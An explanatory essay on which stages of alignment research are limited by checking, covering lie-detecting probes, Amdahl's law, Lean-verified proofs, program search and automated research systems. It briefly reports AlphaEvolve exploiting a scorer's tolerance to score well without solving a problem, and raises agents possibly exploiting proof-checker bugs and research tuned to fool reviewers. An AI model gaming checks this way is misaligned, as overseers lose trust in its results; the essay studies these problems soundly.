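# Which steps of alignment research are limited by checking rather than by ideas

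## The stages of a research result and how to find the slowest one

Alignment research is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to show that they do. Most of it falls into four kinds. Research on training methods looks for ways to change a model's behaviour, for example by rewarding honest answers. Interpretability is the study of the mechanisms inside a trained neural network that produce its behaviour. Evaluations test how a model behaves, or would behave, where safety is at stake. Theory consists of definitions, arguments and proofs, often about systems that nobody has built yet. Until recently people did nearly all of this work. AI agents (models that write code, run it and act on the results for hours at a time) now do a growing share, and a laboratory can start a thousand agents far more easily than it can hire ten researchers. How much knowledge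 the agents add depends on which step of the research was slowest.

### One claim, three stages

A research result begins with hypothesis generation, in which someone proposes an idea, explanation, method or conjecture that a test could support or refute. The experiment covers everything from collecting the data to computing the final numbers. In theoretical work, an attempted proof takes its place. Verification means checking whether the result is correct, whether it holds outside the setting where the researchers found it, and whether it means what they say it means. Real projects move back and forth between these stages, and a careful researcher checks while experimenting, but the stages are distinct enough to count the hours spent on each.

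One example is the claim that a linear probe can detect when a language model is lying. The model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. A linear probe, one of the simplest tools for reading those numbers, multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. If lies reliably score higher than honest answers, the probe might serve as a lie detector.

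*Rift* (2026), a paper on signs of deception in language models, contains a small version of this project. The hypothesis was that a model represents lying the same way whatever the subject, so a probe trained on lies about one subject should detect lies about another. The researchers used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and collected honest and false answers about 12 facts in each of three subjects: geography, science and history. They trained the probe on one subject and tested it, without further training, on the other two. A probe trained only on geography separated lies from honest answers perfectly in science and history.

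The false answers followed a common template, and the researchers point out that the probe may have reached its perfect score by picking up the template's surface structure and nothing specific to deception. They propose a stricter test that would train the probe on one format of deception and try it on another. The project has a hypothesis and a completed experiment, but it is still unclear whether the probe detects lies.

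### Four questions inside verification

Asking whether a result is right runs together four questions that differ a good deal in what they cost to answer.

*Does the result reproduce?* The easier test is to rerun the original code on the original data and check that the numbers match. AI systems can now do this. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, an AI model receives a published paper's code and data and has to replicate the findings. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Repeating a finding on new material takes more work, and findings tend to fail at this step. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes meant to detect truth, at first found a difference between models that deceive because training rewarded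 it and models that deceive because a prompt told them to. The difference did not reappear in matched pairs from other model families.

*Is the method valid?* A method is valid if its measurement tracks the thing it is named after. The same study has an unusually clear example of how this can fail. Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on examples in which the model is told to give a certain answer, gives it, and the answer is true. The label "true" then always coincides with the label "what the model was told to say". Fitting a probe for truth therefore produces the same probe as fitting one for the prescribed answer, and more data of this kind cannot distinguish them.

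Truth and the prescribed answer differ only in deceptive contexts, where the prescribed answer is false. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means the probe tends to rank negatives above positives. In a deceptive context, every "true" label is a "not prescribed" label, and swapping the labels turns an AUC of *a* into 1 − *a*. The probe's AUC as a truth detector and its AUC as a detector of the prescribed answer therefore add up to 1, whatever is going on inside the model. For example, a probe that scores 0.1 for truth scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

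Ordinary testing would miss this. On one variant of the prompt, *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared a refitted probe with one carried over unchanged. Both scored perfectly on compliant examples held out from fitting. On the same set of conflicting trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986.

One stage is checking whether a result holds elsewhere. *Rift* varied the subject matter but kept the model and the style of lying fixed. Testing other models, other styles of lying, and the same model after more training would be further steps. The record for probes is discouraging. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an experiment in which the average AUC outside the probe's home domain fell to 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning that never targeted the probe, though scores varied widely (standard deviation 0.261). A second group reported 0.374 for models prompted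 to lie.

*Does it bear on safety?* A probe could pass every earlier check and still reveal little about whether a far more capable model would deceive its developers when it had something to gain. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers cannot test this directly, because nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as honesty tests or probe scores, and must judge how well these reflect the behaviour they stand in for. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which optimised against ten known failures, states this reservation about its own benchmarks. It also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Introducing that study, Anthropic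 called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though tools exist to quantify deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

Checking gets much harder at each stage. Rerunning code takes machine time. Testing whether the result is valid requires someone who can think of rival explanations, such as the template and the prescribed answer in this case. Judging whether it is relevant to safety requires an opinion about systems that do not exist yet, which experiments on today's models cannot fully settle.

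### Crisp, fuzzy and outcome-gradable work

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe these differences using terms adapted from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A *crisp task*, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. A *fuzzy task* lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the output.

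A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Hardly anyone could write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses easily, and their verdicts are good enough for training or checking an AI system. Checking is harder for *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, where criteria are missing and human judgement is also systematically flawed. A larger panel of reviewers averages out random errors, but if the reviewers share a blind spot, it returns the same wrong verdict with more confidence. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves travel through. Physicists widely accepted it on little evidence, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

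A single project usually contains all of these. In the lie-detector case, writing the probe and computing its AUC are crisp. Deciding whether lies told on request resemble the lies a developer should worry about is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Work that looks crisp often involves many small decisions, so it is easy to misclassify. In automated red teaming, for example, an AI system searches for prompts or situations that make another model misbehave, but a person or an AI must still choose which behaviours to look for, build the test environment, interpret what the model did in it and decide how to present the findings. Each of these choices affects how much anyone should trust the result.

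An *outcome-gradable problem* is one where a researcher can measure success with a score fixed in advance. The term comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* gave a team of AI agents the problem of training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and graded the agents' methods on held-out test data. They note that most alignment research today is not outcome-gradable. "Outcome-gradable" and "crisp" overlap but are not the same. A proof is crisp, but a half-finished proof has no score that an agent could improve. A problem can also be outcome-gradable while the choice of score remains a fuzzy judgement, because researchers can use the score to tell which of two methods did better on the test, but not whether the test measures the right thing.

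In the 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some of it is "number go up" work, which has a clear metric. Much research on training methods can take this form, such as work to lower a model's measured rate of sycophancy. A larger part, including most interpretability and much of the work on evaluations, resembles normal empirical science, in which researchers argue about what an experiment showed and settle the argument with more experiments. The rest is conceptual, and includes threat models, overall strategies, and the parts of theory that yield neither a testable prediction nor a formal proof. People can check conceptual work only by thinking and arguing about it, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record at this fairly weak, pointing to persistent disagreements in philosophy and futurism.

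People have evaluated research in physics and biology rather well, and Carlsmith is optimistic that they can evaluate experimental alignment research about equally well, whether humans or AIs produce it. Bowkis and colleagues object that the sciences owe their record less to good individual judgement than to iteration, in which later experiments exposed mistaken ideas that had survived for a while. They argue that alignment cannot rely on this, because an over-optimistic assessment might lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

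Further experiments can settle whether a probe's result reproduces, whether its method is valid and whether the result carries over to other present-day models, so Carlsmith's comparison with biology seems fair on those questions. The objection is strong only on the question of what those findings imply for a more capable successor. Carlsmith largely grants this, treating the case for a system's safety as partly a conceptual project even when all the evidence in it is empirical.

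### Finding the stage that sets the pace

A research group deciding where to put its AI agents can ask whether doubling its number of ideas, with everything else unchanged, would give it more confirmed results by the end of the year. If so, it is short of ideas. If the new ideas would only add to a backlog, the limit is at a later stage, and the group can ask the same question about doubling its experiments. The group has a *verification bottleneck* if more ideas and more experiments would both add few confirmed results because checking cannot keep up.

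Wen and colleagues have far more promising directions in their field than researchers to pursue them, so extra ideas alone would add little. With agents both proposing and running the experiments, they see the bottleneck moving to evaluation design, which means finding scores that agents can raise without overfitting to them. Checking is not always the slow part, though, since they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. But that problem could be graded by outcome, and the methods were built from familiar ingredients. They expect ideas that are harder to verify to appear later if agents are trained on outcomes alone.

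Work piles up in front of the slowest stage, so a group can test whether checking is the slowest stage by counting the finished experiments that nobody has checked, then counting again a month later. The pile is a problem only if it is growing, which means that results arrive faster than people check them. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how the team behind Anthropic's coding tool records the number of human approvals and comments on each proposed change, and how long the change waits on a person. The team also tracks how often it has to undo a change and how often something breaks. If those rates go up, faster review hasn't saved time, because people now spend the hours on repairs. An alignment group could record how long each result waits to be checked and the share of accepted results that it later withdraws.

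A queue can be misleading because the work may be waiting for a machine rather than a person. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI*, from September 2026, reports that automated test jobs grew 25-fold in six months, and that engineers patched the test-selection service three times before they found a lasting solution. A group with no queue may have stopped checking, so the number of confirmed results matters, and a rising number of papers can't replace it.

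Last, the group should compare the hours each stage takes with the hours available from people who can do that work. If checking a result takes ten hours and only one person in the group is competent to do it, the group can check at most four results in a forty-hour week, however many agents are producing ideas.

### Two illustrations

The numbers in both of these calculations are invented, to show how the arithmetic behaves.

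**Illustration 1: speeding up everything except checking.** A result takes 10 hours for the idea, 20 for the experiment and 10 for checking, or 40 in total. If AI agents make the idea and the experiment ten times faster, the total falls to 1 + 2 + 10 = 13 hours, so the group works about three times as fast. Even if ideas and experiments took no time, the 10 hours of checking would remain, so the group could work at most 40 ÷ 10 = 4 times as fast as it did originally.

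Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Here *p* is 0.75 and *s* is 10, which gives 3.08. The change in proportions has a practical consequence. Checking took a quarter of the time at the start and takes 77% of it afterwards. Halving the checking time would have saved 5 hours out of 40 before the agents arrived, and saves 5 out of 13 now. It would bring the total down to 8 hours, a fivefold gain on the original 40. Making the ideas and experiments another ten times faster would bring it only to 10.3.

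**Illustration 2: an imperfect check.** A group has 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. Its check passes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so 90 true claims and 90 false ones get through. Half of the claims that pass are false, even though the check gives the right verdict 90% of the time.

Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect on the outcome. Each row below has 1,000 claims, and the check passes 90% of the true ones.

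| Claims that are true | False claims that slip through | True claims passed | False claims passed | Wrong among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 10% | 30% | 90 | 270 | 75% |
| 10% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |

When hypotheses take almost no effort to produce, people and agents test long shots they would once have skipped, so the share of true claims drops and a group can move down the first three rows. The fourth row reflects a worry Bowkis and colleagues raise about AI-generated research. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues add that the volume of work pressures reviewers to hurry. A check that stopped nine in ten false claims when people wrote them may stop a good deal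 fewer when an agent writes them.

The last row shows the effect of a stricter check. Adding a second check of the original quality has close to the same effect. In that case, 81 true claims and 9 false ones pass both checks, so a tenth of the claims that pass are false. These figures assume that the two checks make independent errors, but checks that share a method or a model may well make the same ones.

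If we combine the two illustrations, checking 1,000 claims at 10 hours each takes 10,000 hours, roughly five years of one person's working time, and yields 90 true results mixed with 90 false ones. Checking faster would save time but usually lets more false claims through.

### Code output and code review at Anthropic

This has gone furthest in software. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code going into the company's codebase, with engineers directing and reviewing. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated their own output at about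 four times what it would have been without AI, which Anthropic thinks is also somewhat high. Outside figures suggest that the gap between code written and value delivered can be much wider. Addy Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review* (2026), interprets data from the analytics firm GitClear as showing roughly four times the code for about 10% more delivered value, with all of the code still needing review.

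The June essay warned that if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck to AI development. It later reports that code review inside the company had already become a bottleneck, and cites Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) describes the same pattern in the team that builds the coding tool, where writing code now rarely slows the work down but verification, code review and security do.

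Output has kept climbing since. In the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times the 2024 daily average, according to a report on the company's stock-market filing by a Chinese financial news site, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). People could not have read all of that. Osmani, Lunt and Wang explain that the coding-tool team handed most of the reading to machines. Claude reviews each change before any person sees it, and a classifier then decides whether the change needs zero, one or two human approvals. Some parts of the code always require human approval. Between June and September the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%.

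That is good evidence that machine review can relieve a human bottleneck, at least where mistakes come to light. When Anthropic re-examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that automated review would have stopped about a third of them. The team can tolerate the rest because bad code tends to break something that people notice, and because the team has worked hard to make changes quick to undo. If a research group accepts a false claim about a model's honesty, there may be no visible failure to alert it to the mistake.

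## What automated-science systems in other fields show about checking

Several sciences already use AI systems for large parts of their work, but they differ considerably in how they find mistakes. Their experience is a rough guide to which alignment results people could rely on as fast as machines produce them. The most important factors are how many resources a check takes and how conclusive it is. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts two extremes. In mathematics and program search, a computer can verify a candidate solution with negligible resources, often immediately. Systems can therefore generate many candidates and keep the best, which has already improved the bounds for some decades-old open problems. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

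### Mathematics: proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant for precise definitions, statements and formal proofs. Lean users build on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

A small theorem shows how the checking works. Lean defines addition of natural numbers by two rules, *n* + 0 = *n* and *n* + (*k* + 1) = (*n* + *k*) + 1. Neither rule covers a zero on the left, so the statement that 0 + *n* = *n* for every *n* needs a proof. For *n* = 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. If 0 + *k* = *k* for some number *k*, then the second rule turns 0 + (*k* + 1) into (0 + *k*) + 1, which equals *k* + 1, so the statement also holds for *k* + 1. By induction, it holds for every *n*.

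Lean records every step of a proof and the rule that justifies it. A small program called the kernel then checks that each rule applies, and rejects the proof if any step isn't justified by a rule. Long proofs are checked the same way, and can use theorems that have already been proved as steps. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first, so an AI system can freely use guesses to search for a proof.

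Trust in a Lean proof depends on the kernel, the program that checks it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good in 2026 at finding bugs in the Lean kernel and other proof checkers. Some people began to worry that an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The standard protection is to export the proof and run several checkers written by different people on it, in the hope that they do not share a bug. Breitner also built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

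These precautions were soon tested on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

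They had to establish four things. The formal statement had to match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had already vetted it because it was part of Mathlib before the proof existed. The code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. The theorem at the end of the 17 million lines had to be the Mathlib statement, and two independent tools confirmed that it was. Finally, the proof had to be valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did con-leche and several third-party checkers written in other programming languages.

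Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check, run on servers at the University of Waterloo, that included a search for hidden assumptions. Lean allows a user to declare any statement an axiom, so a dishonest or careless user could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it. The search found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations they rely on and found no errors.

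On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. The most thorough check, which compared the statements and ran six kernels, took five hours.

Understanding has moved much more slowly. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no paper in ordinary language and said of the long version, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses, stated in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar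 prize for the problem, expects "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous to reach, according to its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December. Its prize rules are based on both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

Mathematicians can tolerate this gap for a while, since a theorem is safe to use even if nobody can explain its proof. The gap would matter more for a proof about an AI system, because someone has to judge whether the assumptions fit the real system, and that is hard without knowing which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

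Even in mathematics, checking takes effort and computing power. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog about how far to trust such claims, describes the episode. The post mainly discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, 290 of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error. Xena warned in mid-November that nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of the papers with code, although nothing prevented it.

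People ran those tests on the Riemann proof within a day because they cared about the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of a less important theorem needs the same tests but has to wait until someone cares enough to run them.

### Program search with an automatic scorer

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on problems where one program can construct an answer and another can score it. A language model receives earlier programs with their scores and proposes changes. An automatic scorer runs each new program and grades its output, and the best programs become inputs to the next round. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, the system matched the best known construction in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

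One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses when applied twice. A checker can verify this without trusting the search that found it. Each of the 16 entries in the answer must be a sum of four particular products, so the checker can expand the proposed recipe and compare the coefficient of every possible product in every entry. If all 16 × 256 = 4,096 coefficients match, the recipe is correct for every pair of matrices.

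The check shows that the recipe works, but not why. It also doesn't show that 48 is the smallest possible number, which would need a proof about all possible recipes, or whether someone published the same thing in 1970.

The guarantee also depends on the scorer's code. Terence Tao, who tested AlphaEvolve on a large batch of problems with three other mathematicians in 2025, described a search for a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Their scorer treated distances as equal if they agreed to within a small tolerance. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, which made the differences between distances too small for the scorer to detect, so the polygon scored well without solving the problem. The mathematicians had to put real effort into writing scorers that the search could not exploit, for example by calculating exactly instead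 of rounding.

In this case a person could see the trick by looking at the picture, then fix the scorer. Such problems are harder to spot when the score is an average over a benchmark. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*, distinguishes two uses of AlphaEvolve-style search. In some mathematical problems an outside check can certify the final answer, but in specialised versions that optimise code, progress comes mainly from better benchmark numbers. A program that runs faster on the benchmark's inputs may be slower, or wrong, on inputs nobody included. Most scores in alignment research are of this second kind, and honesty has no outside check equivalent to the 4,096 coefficients.

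### Written proofs and panels of AI reviewers

Much of theoretical computer science falls between these cases. Researchers write proofs in ordinary language with some mathematics, and other researchers check them by reading. Kulkarni's system, Algorithmist, automates both roles. One agent looks for ideas and proofs, and a second turns them into pseudocode and working programs. A panel of reviewer agents then looks for flaws in the result. One looks for gaps in the proof, another checks whether the idea is new, and others test whether the code matches the paper. The researcher agents then revise and resubmit.

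Kulkarni tried Algorithmist on problems in differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published output of a calculation barely depends on any one person's data. For extracting common word sequences from private text, Algorithmist produced a method that kept the guarantee and improved usefulness by 5 to 84% across four datasets. It also found a flaw in a proof that Kulkarni and several colleagues had published in 2020, which was meant to show that an algorithm for pooling items from many users was private. Algorithmist constructed a counterexample with three items, and an empirical audit also found that the code did not provide the promised privacy.

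The two kinds of result differ in how much checking they still need. Anyone can work through a counterexample with three items, and if it holds, the old proof is wrong, whatever produced the counterexample. To check the new method's proof, a reader has to go through every step and notice what is missing. Kulkarni reports that the reviewer panels substantially improve the quality and rigour of the work but, like human peer review, do not guarantee that it is correct. The experts who once had to build every step from theorem to working system are now supposed to spend their time validating and certifying the agents' output. More rounds of AI review reduce the errors in that output, but nobody can tell from the reviews alone by how much.

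Translating each proof into Lean would settle whether it is valid, but would take a good deal of extra work. Kulkarni argues that researchers would still want the ordinary-language version, because people can seldom follow a formal proof easily. The Riemann proof fits that description well. A group could reasonably want both versions, the formal one for Lean's kernel to check and the ordinary-language one for its own understanding. It would then have to check that both contain the same argument.

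### Systems that write whole studies

Edison Scientific released Kosmos, an AI research system, in November 2025. A user supplies a dataset and a question. Kosmos then runs many agents for up to 12 hours to analyse the data and search the literature, and writes a report that links each statement to the code or paper it came from. An average run wrote about 42,000 lines of code and read about 1,500 papers. Scientists who worked with the system estimated that a long run was equivalent to about six months of their own research.

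Edison had independent scientists judge 102 statements from three of these reports. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate, but accuracy varied a lot by type of statement.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Statements behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The counts in the last column are the whole numbers that fit the percentages. A synthesis statement combines analyses and literature into an interpretation, such as a proposed mechanism for a disease. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. A gap still seems likely, because interpretations are harder to check. A scientist can rerun an analysis or open a cited paper, and an agent could do the same while writing the report, but there is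 no comparable test for whether an interpretation is right. Edison itself warned that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

The overall 79.4% is the least useful of these numbers to a reader, because people commission a study for its conclusions, and those are mostly synthesis. Synthesis is less reliable than analysis, so finding that the first dozen analyses in a report are sound is weak evidence that its conclusions are correct.

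Kosmos is a year old, and newer systems may well do better. Confirmation of their findings outside the computer would show whether they do. Zitnik wrote in August 2026 that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that accounts of the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment and back to a revised hypothesis, are still often anecdotal.

### A fast laboratory whose products chemists disputed

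Confirming results with physical experiments has its own problems, as a 2023 case shows. Researchers in Berkeley, California, built A-Lab, where robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the results with X-rays. The researchers used data from several sources, including Google DeepMind, to choose targets that computers had predicted to be stable. By their original count, the lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

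X-rays scatter from a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. To identify its products, A-Lab's software compared the measured pattern with the one it expected from the target compound. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reexamined the products and published a rebuttal in 2024, concluding that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that automated fitting of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable, and that the predictions had a systematic weakness. The predicted compounds gave each element its own position in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share positions. When they do, the result is often a mixture that chemists already know.

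Nobody disputes that the robots made powders quickly, but people disagree about what the powders were. The software used to identify them was set up to look for the target material. The truth probes in the previous section failed in a similar way, because one set of data fitted two descriptions and the test could not tell them apart. In both cases, more data of the same kind would not have solved the problem, and people found it only because they had a rival explanation in mind.

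DeepMind's predictions drew similar criticism. According to Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, the company said in 2023 that it had discovered 2.2 million crystal structures, but the materials scientists who analysed the compounds found "mostly junk". Both episodes are old by this field's standards, but they still show how a system's claimed discoveries can include things that a specialist would recognise as familiar or useless.

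### What working scientists report

These are individual systems, and ordinary scientists may not have noticed the same problem with checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders. The best figures on scientists' experience come from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists.

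The scientists said AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Codreanu, whom Hall quotes, says that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

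The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and they gave estimates rather than counts. A backlog of untested hypotheses shows that ideas now arrive faster than experiments can test them. But a biologist with a long list and one laboratory is limited by how many experiments the laboratory can run, which is a different problem from a verification bottleneck. The hours spent on checking are better evidence of a verification bottleneck, and even after subtracting those hours, most people still save a lot of time overall.

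Usage records suggest that scientists leave a lot of AI output without comment. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists came back to clarify, check or revise the output after about a third of their requests. This is a minimum, since they could also check an answer without telling the chatbot. They followed up more often when the request needed greater expertise, which is somewhat reassuring.

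One way to handle a backlog is to test the best ideas first, but somebody has to pick them. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. The study also found that no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the hypothesis that an effect does not exist. Null hypotheses are useful for checking, and a backlog without them contains only proposed effects.

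### What carries over to alignment

The shortage of laboratory time mostly does not affect alignment research. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still run only a limited range of experiments, mainly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Alignment researchers experiment on models, so their agents can go from an idea to a finished result without any physical work. The agents may have to wait for computing power, but alignment researchers should still finish their experiments faster than biologists do, and find out sooner whether they can interpret the results.

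Alignment research looks more like Kosmos than like Lean in this respect. Agents can rerun an analysis of a model's behaviour, confirm that a cited paper contains the cited result, and check a formal proof. But whether the behaviour amounts to deception, or would persist in a more capable model, is an interpretive claim, or synthesis statement. A group that receives a long AI-written report on a model can therefore leave much of the rerunning to other agents, and should focus its scarce expert hours on the interpretive claims, preferably with someone assigned to look for a second explanation for the same data.

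The cases also suggest settling the check before the search begins and keeping it out of the searcher's control. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib before Claude had proved it, and the checkers came from people with no stake in the outcome. The polygon scorer was also fixed in advance, but it had a flaw, which the mathematicians found because they looked at the winning answer as well as its score. A-Lab used its own software to decide whether it had succeeded. An alignment group can copy the Riemann arrangement for a proof. For a problem whose outcome can be graded, it can at least inspect the winning answers, as the mathematicians did. For an interpretive claim, there may be no check to settle in advance, beyond writing down what observation would count against it.

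The comparison fails in one important respect, because all these fields depend on corrections that arrive after publication. OpenAI's sign error led to retractions, chemists found errors in A-Lab's list some months after it appeared, and the faulty privacy proof went uncorrected for about six years. Most such mistakes do limited damage before they are corrected. A wrong entry in a list of materials, for example, mainly wastes other chemists' time. The privacy proof is an exception, because anyone who had published data with the algorithm it covered could later repair the code but could not take the data back.

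Mistakes in much of alignment research can be fixed later, as they can in chemistry. If a training method doesn't reduce sycophancy, the developer can train the model again. The exception, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, is a claim that a model is safe, since people may deploy the model before anyone finds the mistake. Even the slowest checks on such a claim have to be finished before anyone acts on it, so a plan that relies on agents to speed up the research has to leave time for them.

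## Alignment training methods: searching against a fixed score

Work on training methods is the easiest of the four kinds of alignment research to run like a program search. A researcher changes how a model learns, scores the new model on a benchmark and keeps the change if the score goes up. An AI agent can repeat this loop continuously. Researchers connected with Anthropic's fellowship programme tried this at least three times in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces known safety failures, such as sycophancy and political bias, by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. In two larger experiments, in April and August, people set the scoring method in advance and agents did nearly everything else, which makes it possible to see whether ideas, experiments or checks had been limiting the work.

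### A weak teacher and a strong student

People train today's models partly by telling them which answers are good. If models come to know much more than people do, some of that feedback will be wrong, and people may not notice. Weak-to-strong supervision studies a small version of this problem, using a weak model in place of people. The weak model labels examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and researchers measure how well the stronger model performs. The stronger model can outperform the weak one, because the training may bring out abilities it already had.

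The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here *weak* is the teacher's accuracy, *student* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and *ceiling* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student with 65% accuracy has a PGR of (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25. A student with 58% accuracy has a PGR of −0.1.

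The gap in this example is only 20 points, so each point of accuracy moves the PGR by 0.05, and a small error in measuring accuracy becomes a fairly large error in the score. Calculating a PGR also requires correct labels, both for the ceiling and for the test. Researchers have those labels here because the teacher is only standing in for people, but they will not have them for questions that people cannot answer.

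Wen and colleagues used two open-weight models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chat responses. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own sandbox for running code, and they shared a forum for findings and a store of programs. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples. They kept the labels out of the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. After five days and a total of 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In the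 invented example, the people's result would correspond to an accuracy of 64.6% and the agents' result to 79.4%.

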